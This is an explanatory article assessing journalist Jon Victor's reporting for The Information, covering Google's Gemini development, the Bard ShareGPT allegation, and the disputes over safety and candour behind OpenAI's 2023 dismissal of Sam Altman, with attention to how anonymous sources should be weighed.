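# Jon Victor's reporting on OpenAI and Google for The Information

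## Who is Jon Victor, and how should his reports be read?

Jon Victor is a technology journalist best known for his reporting on Google and OpenAI at The Information, a subscription news site in San Francisco. He covered Google's parent company, Alphabet, from October 2022 to July 2024. In 2023 he wrote or co-wrote a series of exclusives about Google's and OpenAI's unreleased models, staff and plans. Exclusives usually rely on unnamed sources, and outsiders can seldom check them on the day they are published. How much readers can rely on them depends on how the reporters got their information.

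### Career

Victor comes from Montreal. He studied philosophy and literature at Yale, where he was managing editor of the Yale Daily News. He joined The Information in June 2018 and covered cryptocurrency from New York until September 2019, according to *Crypto reporter Victor departs The Information* (Roush, 2019), a notice on Talking Biz News, a site that covers jobs in business journalism. One of his scoops about that industry, preserved in an unofficial, undated copy of his posts on X, was that the endowments of Harvard, Stanford, MIT, Dartmouth and the University of North Carolina had each invested in at least one cryptocurrency fund. His later AI stories follow much the same pattern, with people who know about a large institution's private decision revealing it when the institution has no particular reason to announce it.

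He then worked as a business reporter for The Canadian Press, a news agency, before moving to The Logic, a Canadian business and technology site, where he covered banking, payments and financial technology. The Information rehired him in August 2022 to cover Alphabet from San Francisco, as Roush (2022) reported in *The Information hires Victor to cover Alphabet*. He started that October. About eight weeks later, at the end of November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google's response became the main story on his beat.

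In July 2024 he moved to enterprise AI, the AI products that companies sell to other companies. Roush (2024), in *The Information taps Victor to cover enterprise AI*, named Oracle and Salesforce as examples of the companies Victor would cover. The move led to Applied AI, a newsletter that The Information publishes twice a week. In its first edition, on 7 January 2025, Victor introduced himself as its lead writer and said he had reported on technology for seven years.

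### His work on business uses of AI

The newsletter differs from the 2023 exclusives. For it, Victor interviewed customers and software executives and drew his own conclusions. On 23 January 2025, the day after his colleagues broke the news that OpenAI was developing an agent to do the work of a senior software engineer, he argued that this would take longer than OpenAI claimed. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.) His reason, given in the opening that non-subscribers can read, was that OpenAI still had to solve a major data problem before such a product could become widely available.

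By May he was more impressed. He wrote that coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules might not yet build an entire app from scratch, but could soon save developers a lot of time on large existing codebases. Codex, he added, was especially good at finding bugs. Two days later he wrote about the drawbacks of "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and let a model write it. Most customers reported large productivity gains from GitHub Copilot, Cursor or Anthropic's Claude, but the code sometimes didn't work as expected and could expose a business to hacking or a data leak. Both pieces are in The Information's newsletter archive for that spring.

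The warning about security has held up better than the doubts about pace. In January 2026, Victor's colleagues Aaron Holmes and Kevin McLaughlin reported in the same newsletter that websites made with coding tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and others had security flaws, citing research by the security startup Tenzai. A month later, Holmes wrote about Peter Steinberger, creator of the popular agent OpenClaw, who said he did not look at much of the AI-generated code he used. Neither story shows whether a senior engineer's whole job can be automated, which was the question in January 2025, but the second describes a way of working that Victor's readers would then have found reckless.

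His 3 June 2025 piece on Anthropic was gentler. It explained how the company helps the PGA Tour, which runs professional golf tournaments in the United States, give fans data on every shot. Players hit more than 30,000 shots over a four-day event, far too many for broadcasters to comment on each.

Whether Victor still works at The Information in late 2026 is unconfirmed. His latest known byline is a newsletter of 5 June 2025 about an OpenAI-powered assistant for shop staff at Lowe's, the home-improvement chain. Other reporters wrote the editions that followed in June and July, and his name does not appear in the newsletter archive from mid-October 2025 to mid-March 2026. The sign-up page still lists him as the newsletter's writer, but the bylines show that the page is out of date. There is no known notice of his departure. In September 2026 the site was looking for a Google reporter (Roush,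 2026, *The Information seeks a Google reporter*), but Victor had given up that beat two years earlier, so the vacancy does not indicate whether he has left.

### The outlet and the companies he covered

Jessica Lessin, who had covered Silicon Valley for the Wall Street Journal, started The Information in 2013. A standard subscription costs $399 a year. On its subscription page, the company promises only reporting "that's different from anything you'll read anywhere else". Its readers include founders, investors and executives at the companies it covers. In its recruiting material, it claims 700,000 "active readers", who are not necessarily paying subscribers. In *Reporter, Big Money and Tech*, an advertisement for a finance reporter, the company asks for a record of "source-driven reporting and breaking news" and the ability to build a network of sources among investors.

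Subscribers pay for exclusives, so reporters have a strong incentive to publish early, sometimes while events are still unfolding. But many subscribers work in the industry and can recognise a mistake about their own company, and a site that was often wrong would lose them. Because of the paywall, non-subscribers see only the headline and a few opening sentences, and they learn the rest from other outlets' summaries. A summary can drop a qualification that the reporter carefully included, such as the number of sources or the word "considering", so it helps to know whether a detail comes from The Information's own article or from someone else's account of it.

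OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. It later set up a commercial arm under the nonprofit's control, and Altman became chief executive. Its chatbot, ChatGPT, runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, but he returned within days.

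Alphabet had two AI research groups when Victor arrived. Google Brain started inside Google in 2011, and its researchers helped invent the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and its rivals. DeepMind started in London in 2010 as an independent company. Google bought it in 2014, and it became famous for AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Alphabet merged the two groups in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind, which built Gemini, the model family meant to catch up with OpenAI.

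### How such a story is sourced

Some of Victor's stories rest on public material. In spring 2025 he reported that quarterly revenue at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had risen 15%, which readers could check in the company's published results. Internal documents are harder to check because readers normally see only the reporter's description of them. A genuine memo or investor presentation is good evidence of what a company wrote on a certain date, but much weaker evidence of what will happen. For example, Victor reported that same spring that Cohere, a rival of OpenAI, had fallen 85% short of its revenue forecast. Prowly's journalist database lists both stories on its *Jon Victor* page.

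Transcripts of staff meetings are valuable because they record exactly what was said and who said it, so the reporter doesn't have to rely on a source's memory. But the speaker may still be wrong, and an executive talking to worried employees has obvious reasons to reassure them.

Reporting on AI laboratories relies mostly on anonymous sources. Employees there may lose their jobs for talking to the press, so reporters agree to withhold their names and describe them in a phrase such as "a person with knowledge of the situation". That person may have been in the meeting or only heard about it from someone else, and may have a grievance or a stake in the company's share price. Having several sources helps. For a spring 2025 article on working life at Palantir, a data-analysis company, Victor cited five people who had worked there, which is solid support for a general claim about how the company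 runs. But five people who had all heard the same rumour from one colleague would be little better evidence than one. Only the reporter and the editor know how the sources got their information, so the reader has to trust their judgement.

Reporters also put their findings to the company before they publish. If the company confirms a fact, that fact is close to settled. A specific denial ought to lower a reader's confidence, though companies word denials carefully and may deny something slightly different from what the reporter asked. A refusal to comment is not evidence either way. Executives who speak on the record put their names to what they say, but they also have something to sell, as do the customers and suppliers in the Applied AI newsletter.

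The type of claim matters as well as the source. A report that a company cancelled a project is true or false on the day it is published. A report that a company plans to release a product in spring may be accurate when published but out of date by April, because managers change their minds, sometimes in response to the leak. Claims about motive are the least reliable, because even a source who was in the room can only infer why somebody else voted as they did.

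### Shared bylines, an award and a misattributed story

Several of Victor's best-known stories have shared bylines, so nobody outside the newsroom can tell who found which fact. One reporter may have had the decisive source while another supplied the background or wrote the text. When a commentator writes that "Jon Victor revealed" something from a joint story, it is safer to credit Victor and his colleagues together.

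The Information's coverage of Altman's dismissal won the breaking-news prize for small newsrooms from the Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing (SABEW), an American journalists' association. SABEW's *2023 Best in Business Awards* drew 1,103 entries from 181 news organisations. The prize went to eight people: Kate Clark, Amir Efrati, Anissa Gardizy, Aaron Holmes, Stephanie Palazzolo, Jon Victor, Cory Weinberg and Erin Woo. In SABEW's *2023 Best in Business Honorees*, the judges called the stories "well-sourced" and praised their "good, real-time context". The prize recognises a team's work over several chaotic days. It does not measure Victor's part separately or certify every detail the team published.

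In April 2024 Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The story is easy to credit to Victor by mistake because both reporters had shared the SABEW award with him and the subject was close to his own. Aschenbrenner had worked on AI safety and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who took part in the attempt to remove Altman.

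The opening of that article is also carefully sourced. Woo and Palazzolo attributed the firings to one person with knowledge of the situation, used the word "allegedly", and said it was unclear what information the two men had leaked. A reader can conclude with some confidence that OpenAI dismissed the researchers and gave leaking as the reason, but a single source on the dismissal does not establish whether the accusation was fair.

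### A worked example: Musk's new laboratory

In February 2023 Victor announced on X an exclusive report that Elon Musk had "approached artificial intelligence researchers in recent weeks" about forming a research laboratory to develop an alternative to ChatGPT. He tagged no colleagues in the post, although he did tag Efrati in one about Gemini, and Clark and Holmes in one about an OpenAI share sale. The missing tag doesn't prove that he reported the Musk story alone, because a post may not name everyone in the byline.

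The announcement is narrower than it may look. It reports only that conversations took place, when they happened and what they were about, which would all have been true even if every researcher had turned Musk down and no laboratory had ever opened. It leaves open whether anyone had agreed to join, who would pay, what the organisation would be called and when it might have something to show. A headline reading "Musk is building a ChatGPT rival" would have gone well beyond it.

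Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023, about five months after Victor's story. That November it released Grok, a chatbot that competes directly with ChatGPT, and The Information has since run a story on xAI's difficulties in selling Grok to businesses. It is hard to see how Victor's report could have been badly wrong, because a company of this kind has to recruit its scientists before it opens, and xAI went on to pursue the purpose he described. The July launch does not prove, though, that Musk was phoning researchers in February. The report counts as a fairly demanding success because Victor published while the project was still only being discussed and could easily have been abandoned.

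### Views on AI risk

Victor does not appear to have published any view on the dangers of advanced AI. In posts about OpenAI in November 2023, he wrote that a research advance had raised concerns among some staff that the company lacked proper safeguards for selling such advanced models. The opinions he has published, mostly in Applied AI, are about products, prices and how soon a tool will be useful to a business. He contributes reporting to the debate on AI safety, so writers who cite him for a claim about risk are citing what people inside the companies told him and his colleagues.

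## What did he report about Google's response to ChatGPT?

Google opened Bard, its first rival to ChatGPT, to the public on 21 March 2023, with a waiting list for users in the United States and Britain. Eight days later, Victor and his colleague Amir Efrati reported in The Information that Google Brain and DeepMind had put aside years of rivalry and were already building a more powerful model called Gemini. It was meant to match GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. Over the next year, Victor reported on Gemini's training, delays and troubled first months in public.

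### The truce between Google Brain and DeepMind

Little of the March article beyond its headline is free to read, so these details come from other outlets' accounts. According to The Decoder's *"Gemini": Google and Deepmind develop GPT-4 competition*, the joint work began after Bard failed to keep up with ChatGPT. Each group had wanted to build its own rival to GPT-4, which would have taken enormous computing power. A person familiar with the situation told the reporters that the two had "little choice but to work together". The planned model would have a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and Google would train it on tens of thousands of its own AI chips. Jeff Dean, the head of Google Brain, was writing code for it himself.

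The two groups had quarrelled for years, and accounts differ about why. Ynetnews' *AI wars*, another summary of the March article, attributed the disagreements mostly to ethical oversight. Google had promised an ethics board when it bought DeepMind, but outsiders never learned who sat on it. AI analyst Alan Thompson's timeline of the project, *Google DeepMind Gemini* (2026), collects more ordinary grievances from a 2018 report in The Information. Some Google researchers resented that DeepMind earned little and had a "special status" that let it spend years on projects with no payoff. The time difference between London and California made cooperation awkward, and DeepMind objected to a "powered by DeepMind" label on products it had helped to create. Ethics was probably one grievance among several, and Ynetnews alone is weak evidence that it was the main one.

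Google merged the groups on 20 April, 22 days after the article. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that combining the talent in one team would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", as Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis took charge of the new unit. Dean became chief scientist and stopped managing large teams, which fits the report that he had gone back to writing code.

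Victor and Efrati had reported only a joint project between the two groups, and they don't appear to have predicted the merger. But the merger makes their central claim very hard to doubt, and people at Google have since confirmed it. Pichai announced in May that Gemini was in training. In December Dean explained that the name, Latin for "twins", refers to the Brain and DeepMind teams. Their timing also fits a memo from early 2025, in which Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff that it had been "2 years of the Gemini program". The Verge published the memo in *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'*.

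The reported motive, that the teams had little choice, is less certain. Dean gave a friendlier account, saying the teams "knew we wanted to start to work together", but he was a chief scientist explaining a product's name in public and had good reason to sound friendly. Bard's weak start can't be the whole explanation either, because Alphabet was already drawing DeepMind closer before the public could use Bard. Alba and Love noted that Alphabet had announced in February that it would move DeepMind's costs out of its long-term bets and into its corporate accounts.

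The trillion-parameter figure remains unconfirmed. Google gave no details of the architecture in its technical report on Gemini, and Thompson's figure of 1.5 trillion for the largest version is his own estimate.

### The ShareGPT claim

The same article of 29 March also reported that Jacob Devlin, a prominent AI researcher, had left Google for OpenAI after warning Pichai, Dean and other senior managers about how the Bard team was training its model. According to the passage reproduced in 9to5Google's *Bard reportedly used responses from ChatGPT for training, Google denies*, Devlin believed that the team "appeared to be relying heavily on information from ShareGPT", a website where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. He also thought that Bard's answers would come to resemble ChatGPT's. Some Google employees felt that the practice broke OpenAI's terms of service, which barred customers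 from using ChatGPT's output to develop competing models. One source told the reporters that Google stopped using the data after Devlin's warning.

The article reported what Devlin believed, and hedged even that with "appeared". Efrati's post announcing the story, which the technology site Thurrott (2023) reprinted, was blunter, saying the researcher had warned that Bard was "using data from ChatGPT". Readers who saw only the post could easily have taken the allegation for an established fact.

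Google denied it the same day. "Bard is not trained on any data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT," spokesman Chris Pappas told The Verge. When The Verge's Sean Hollister asked whether Google had ever used such data, Pappas declined to answer and referred back to the statement (*Google denies Bard was trained with ChatGPT data*).

Google's denial is in the present tense, so it doesn't rule out earlier use of the data. Devlin left in January, about two months before the public could try Bard, so whatever he objected to happened while the chatbot was still in development. Google could have trained an early version on ShareGPT conversations, dropped them after his complaint, and then truthfully said that the late-March version wasn't trained on them. Devlin may also have been mistaken about how much the team relied on the data, or whether it used the data at all. Hollister fairly called the allegation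 "thirdhand", since readers were getting the reporters' account of what sources said Devlin believed.

Devlin later returned to Google. Victor and Efrati reported this in The Information, citing one person with knowledge of the situation, and wrote that his complaints "became public and embarrassed the tech company". This second article repeats that he complained, but it isn't independent corroboration because the same two reporters wrote both. The report that he complained is credible, but whether Google trained Bard on ChatGPT's output is still an open question.

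### Waiting for Gemini

Victor wrote most of the next stories alone. In June 2023 he reported that Google's researchers were using YouTube, which Google owns, to develop Gemini, citing one person with knowledge of the situation. Another source told him that OpenAI had secretly trained some of its models on YouTube data. Within three months, he had reported that each company had taken material from the other.

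In his August story for The Information, the most detailed of the year, Victor wrote that hundreds of people were preparing to release Gemini that fall, and that the merged teams had to settle differences over everything from remote work to code. Slashdot's *How Google is Planning To Beat OpenAI* (2023) quotes a longer extract, in which he wrote that Gemini would produce text and also create images from written descriptions, an ability he said no one had reported before. A Google vice-president publicly described the same ability in October.

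By mid-September three people with direct knowledge had told Victor that a small group of companies was testing an early version of Gemini. He concluded in The Information that Google was getting close to putting it into its products. Bloomberg Law's *Google Nears Release of Gemini AI to Rival OpenAI* (2023) adds that the testers did not have the largest version, which the free opening of Victor's article does not mention. That month his *OpenAI Hustles to Beat Google to Launch 'Multimodal' LLM* also described a race between the two companies to release the next multimodal model, one that handles images as well as text. OpenAI's planned model was called Gobi.

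In November Victor reported that Google had promised Gemini to some cloud customers by that month but was now telling them to expect it in the first quarter of 2024. Two people with direct knowledge gave him the new date. The full text of *Google Delays Release of Gemini AI That Aims to Compete With OpenAI* specifies that the delay concerned the large model, which Google was still finalising, and notes that outside developers had already tested smaller ones. The free opening is less precise, so anyone who read only that would have thought the report wrong when Google began offering cloud customers Gemini Pro, the middle-sized version, on 13 December. One source inferred that Google wanted to strengthen its own consumer products before giving developers the large model. That was a good guess, because consumers got it in February 2024, while in January Google was still telling developers and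 businesses to expect broad access later in the year.

### The December delay

At the start of December, Victor and Efrati reported that Google had delayed Gemini's public debut to January and that Pichai had scrapped launch events planned for the following week in California, New York and Washington. Two people with knowledge of the decision told them about the delay, but only one gave the reason, that Gemini "didn't reliably handle some non-English queries". Li wrote in *Google delays Gemini launch from next week to January* that the Washington event was for politicians and policymakers, and that the sources thought Gemini had matched GPT-4 "in some respects".

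On 4 December the reporters added an update at the top of the article. One person had told them that Google now planned a virtual preview, perhaps that week. Google announced Gemini two days later and put Gemini Pro into its Bard chatbot. It released Ultra, the largest version, on 8 February 2024 and renamed Bard Gemini the same day.

| What Victor and Efrati reported | What happened |
|---|---|
| Google scrapped in-person events planned for the week of 4 December | Google launched Gemini on 6 December, after the reported switch to a virtual preview |
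| Google put the public debut off to January | Pro came out in December and Ultra in February |
| A virtual preview could come as soon as that week (update of 4 December) | Google announced Gemini on 6 December |
| Cloud customers would not get the primary version until 2024 | They got Pro on 13 December 2023, but not Ultra |

The January date was therefore wrong for both versions, and Gemini debuted in the week Google had first planned to hold the events. Google may have changed its mind after the story appeared, or the sources may have known that the events were off and assumed that the launch was postponed too. The reporters corrected the story in an update before the launch, though they relied on one person for the correction.

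Summaries made the error worse. On 3 December, The Decoder told readers that Bard would not get Gemini until the following year, which proved wrong within three days. On 5 December, it added the preview to *Google to demonstrate GPT-4 competitor "Gemini" this week* (2023).

Later reports support the reason given for the delay better than the date. Liedtke and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Google's Gemini AI launches to the public* that Google launched with some languages left for later. The view that Gemini matched GPT-4 in some respects is also close to Google's claim in February that Ultra beat GPT-4 on some benchmarks, which Victor's colleague Kalley Huang reported in The Information.

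### Did competition make Google less cautious?

The best evidence that ChatGPT made Google move faster is the timing. Google announced LaMDA, the language model that Bard was developed from, in May 2021, but offered the public nothing like ChatGPT for the next 18 months. It opened Bard to users less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

In an autumn 2023 newsletter for The Information, Victor described what Google's response was like for staff. He wrote that managers on the Bard team, which had grown to several hundred people, told staff to work at "Bard speed". Legal reviews of new features could start and finish in a day, and a feature that might once have taken three months took a week. People who had worked on the team told him that the pace had startled some colleagues and invigorated others. The faster reviews may have been just as careful, though, if lawyers set aside other work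 to do them.

That April, workers had told Bloomberg that Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up, and that the rush had left some staff demoralised. Their accounts independently support the idea that standards fell as well as waiting times, though some of those workers may have had a grievance.

Victor also reported signs of caution at Google. In the August story, quoted in Thompson's timeline, he wrote that Google's lawyers had made researchers remove training data taken from textbooks because copyright holders might object. In November he described a "cautious approach" to using Gemini in Bard, and a Google employee told him that Bard's factual error in an early demonstration still haunted some of the people involved. According to Thurrott, the error had helped cut Google's market value by $100 billion in a day. Most of this caution concerned lawsuits and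 embarrassment. The December delay is similar, since a model that performs poorly in other languages is more a commercial problem than a dangerous one. None of these stories describes Google skipping a test for serious harm, or holding a model back because it had failed one.

The caution didn't prevent a worse embarrassment soon after Google renamed the chatbot, when the public ridiculed it for racist responses. In early March 2024 Hassabis told his staff that their job was to build the underlying technology and that others at Google were responsible for delivering it to users, according to a person who heard him and spoke to Victor for a profile. Problems could plausibly be missed under that division of labour, which Pichai ended that October by moving the chatbot team into DeepMind. Martin Peers, another writer at The Information, criticised the old arrangement for a different reason in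 *Google Fixes AI Structural Flaw*, saying it had slowed Google's efforts to compete with OpenAI.

Google's leaders continued to complain that the company was too careful and too slow. In the 2025 memo, Brin told AI staff to stop "building nanny products". In April 2026 he urged DeepMind to move faster as Anthropic pulled ahead, according to *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026). Those complaints are hard to reconcile with the idea that Google had abandoned its caution in 2023. In August 2026, more than three years after the two labs set aside their rivalry, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and Dean left to start a company, Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). The Verge suggested in *The messy politics behind Google's big AI shakeup* that the causes may have included pressure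 to ship products sooner and ethical conflicts inside the company.

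## What did he report about safety and the firing of Sam Altman?

On the evening of Friday 17 November 2023, a few hours after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Victor and three colleagues reported in The Information that employees had been arguing about whether the company was developing AI safely enough. Directors and executives have since explained the decision in interviews, in a deposition and in court. Their accounts support the report of these arguments much better than they support the idea that the board removed Altman for taking too many risks, which a reader could easily infer from the article.

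### Five days in November

OpenAI's board had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. On 16 November the other four, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, signed a document ending Altman's employment, as Field reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They announced the next day that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit within hours, according to Data Center Dynamics.

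Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever signed too. OpenAI reinstated Altman late on Tuesday 21 November. Shear said he was "deeply pleased" with the result, Fortune (2023) reported.

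### The story about safety disputes

Victor wrote *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI 'Safety'* with Stephanie Palazzolo, Anissa Gardizy and Amir Efrati. The article's main claim is that the dismissal "followed internal arguments among employees" about safety. In the first three paragraphs, which anyone can read, The Information attributes this to people with knowledge of the situation, without saying how many. The reporters wrote that the arguments came before the dismissal, but not that they caused it.

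The reporters had a transcript of a hurried staff meeting held after the firing. At least two employees asked Sutskever whether the firing amounted to a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". The free part of the article ends before his answer, but longer extracts that readers copied online include it. Sutskever said he could understand why someone would choose the word "coup", but he disagreed with it. He said this was "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", which was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can reason the way humans do, benefits everyone. When someone asked whether "backroom removals" were a good way to govern such an important company, he conceded that there was "a not ideal element to it".

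The link between the arguments and the firing is an indirect inference. The reporters wrote that some employees took their colleagues' question to Sutskever about a coup to imply that he may have felt Altman was selling the technology too quickly, at the expense of safety. In the answers quoted in those extracts, Sutskever talks about the nonprofit's mission but does not mention the speed of development or any unsafe product.

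The site's short summary, posted at 7:13 that evening, was less precise. Its headline said that OpenAI's "leaders" had split over safety, rather than its employees, and the line below said the divisions "could explain" Altman's abrupt departure, according to The Information's briefing archive.

Other reporting soon supported the claim that leaders had disagreed. One anonymous source in The Japan Times said Altman had debated AI safety, the speed of development and commercialisation with the board, and with Sutskever in particular. Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by Fortune (2023), gave a similar account and said the tension came to a head at OpenAI's first developer conference that month. The two accounts may share a source. Six months later Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with Sutskever, resigned and publicly complained that OpenAI had let safety "take a backseat to shiny products",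 as ABC News noted in *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*. His complaint makes it hard to doubt that people at OpenAI disagreed about safety.

### Three resignations

Victor and Efrati also broke the news that three senior researchers had resigned on the Friday night: Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who ran a team evaluating risks from AI; and Szymon Sidor, who had been at OpenAI for seven years. Several people told the reporters that the three had told associates they were resigning. All three returned after Altman did. Pachocki later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, and *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, an account of later disputes about research, refers to him by that title.

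The reporters' interpretation of the departures is less certain than the departures themselves. At the start of their article in The Information, they wrote that the resignations showed "immense disappointment" at Altman's removal and underscored "long-simmering divisions" about safety practices. Madry's job was to worry about the dangers of AI, but he resigned over Altman's dismissal rather than any carelessness at OpenAI, so he was objecting to a decision that the board had supposedly made for the sake of safety.

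Personal loyalty may better explain the resignations. Pachocki and Sidor had worked with Brockman on a program that played the video game Dota 2. The Verge's *Three high-level OpenAI researchers have quit* (2023) repeated this detail from the full article. Sutskever later described a different kind of quarrel, complaining that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

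### The $86 billion share sale

On the Saturday, Victor, Kate Clark and Aaron Holmes reported that the firing had jeopardized a planned sale of employees' shares. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading the purchase, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. One person familiar with the deal said it was in its final stages and could close as soon as the following month. Three former employees who had planned to sell said they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price if it did.

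These former employees had money at stake and good reason to worry, but they may not have known what Thrive would do. By Saturday night, The Information had updated the article to say that the sale "appeared safe" as staff worked to bring Altman and Brockman back.

After Altman's reinstatement, Clark and another colleague, Maria Heeter, reported that the deal was back on track at the same $86 billion valuation. The Information said investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. The Financial Times also reported that the sale was going ahead, according to PYMNTS in *OpenAI Plans Share Sale Following Leadership Turmoil*. The deal's recovery didn't prove the first story wrong, because the reporters had correctly written that the sale was in doubt and hadn't claimed that Thrive had withdrawn.

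### Why the board dismissed Altman

By Saturday morning, an internal OpenAI memo had attributed Altman's firing to a "breakdown in communication" and ruled out "malfeasance". The Information reported on it less than a day after the safety story. The memo is weak evidence about the board's motives. Brockman said that no manager except Murati had known of the firing in advance, so whoever wrote the memo had only hours to find out what the directors were thinking.

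Shear had asked the board for its reasons before he took the job. In a statement posted on X, Shear (2023) wrote that it "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different". Some readers argued that he would have left out "specific" if safety had played no part. That is a reasonable reading of the sentence, but Shear later said in an interview that he saw no significant difference between Altman's beliefs and the board's about the dangers of AI or how soon powerful systems would arrive. He also wrote in 2023 that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models, which seems inconsistent with the board wanting to halt commercialisation.

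The law firm WilmerHale reached a similar conclusion in March 2024, after dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents. In its summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in trust", not to concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their powers, but too quickly and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". But it also concluded that the old board's statement about his lack of candour had accurately described its reasons for firing him. OpenAI published only the summary, and the committee that hired the firm belonged to the new board formed when Altman came back.

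Altman's alleged lack of candor partly concerned safety. Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that he had "on multiple occasions" given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked. She also said that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

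Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey gave an example in an excerpt from *The Optimist*, a 2025 book about Altman. Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes Hagey's account. The Decoder, in *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, concluded that Hagey's reporting added support to the view that safety was central to the firing. The examples show that the directors were thinking about safety, but these incidents would also have mattered to a board with no view on how fast OpenAI should move, because directors can't oversee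 a chief executive who misinforms them.

Toner's dispute with Altman began over safety and soon became about honesty. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that described Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. According to Fortune (2024), she said Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, which was already discussing whether to fire him. The 2023 stories presented Sutskever as the leading voice for caution, but he said in an October 2025 deposition that he had thought publishing the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" and had at one point supported her removal. He was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change to a for-profit company, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

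Sutskever's deposition is the most direct evidence of why he turned against Altman. At the independent directors' request, he had written them a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and playing them off against each other. He thought the board should fire Altman. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

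One item in the memo did concern safety. Sutskever alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about whether OpenAI's legal chief, Jason Kwon, thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before the company's deployment safety board. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, and admitted that he had never spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati testified that Kwon and Altman had told her different things and that, to be safe, she made sure the review took place. If her account is right, the episode is better evidence that Altman misled a colleague than that OpenAI released a model without reviewing it.

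Musk's case went to trial in spring 2026. Murati said in testimony played to the court that her concerns had been "completely management related". Field reported that Toner described a pattern of deceit, resistance to oversight and manipulation of the board's procedures. McCauley said that Altman had not been forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Sutskever came closest to combining the two explanations. He testified that Altman's behavior did not help with "any grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely among those goals, Reuters reported in *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

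Altman disputed the charge of dishonesty, telling the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI on Musk's claims against the company. The jury was not deciding whether the directors had been right to fire Altman.

People who think safety was the real reason can point to the board's purpose, which was to protect the mission of building AGI for everyone's benefit. It could not do that if its chief executive misreported safety reviews. While the directors were under pressure to bring Altman back, Murati texted him that they did not want his "hand on agi". That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI researchers who had left over safety. Sutskever recalled that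 when executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, Toner replied that letting it collapse could be consistent with the mission, a position that a board worried only about office politics would be unlikely to take.

The case for a loss of trust is still better. Sutskever mainly accused Altman of lying and setting executives against each other, and Murati, who supplied much of his evidence, said her complaints were about management. Toner and McCauley defended the dismissal on similar grounds in The Economist in 2024, citing senior leaders who had told the board of a "toxic culture of lying", as Business Insider reported. Two of their successors on the board replied in the same magazine. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Marcus objected that the two had attacked a strawman, the idea that some immediate safety concern had led to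 the firing. He was right that the former directors' case did not depend on such a concern.

None of these accounts identifies a dangerous model that the board was trying to stop, although journalists reported soon after Altman's return that staff had written to the board about a research advance called Q*. The safety reviews probably mattered because the directors no longer believed what Altman told them about the reviews, among other subjects. Victor and his colleagues had described a real dispute within hours of the firing, but the motive that some employees inferred from it was at best part of the board's reasoning.

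### The departures of August 2024

In August 2024, Palazzolo, Victor and Efrati reported that three more of OpenAI's leaders were leaving or taking time off. Brockman was starting an extended leave, and fellow co-founder John Schulman had gone to Anthropic. Peter Deng, who led product work, had left after about a year. The reporters cited one person with direct knowledge. They said the moves appeared unrelated but showed that OpenAI's leadership "has yet to stabilize" after Altman's firing and return.

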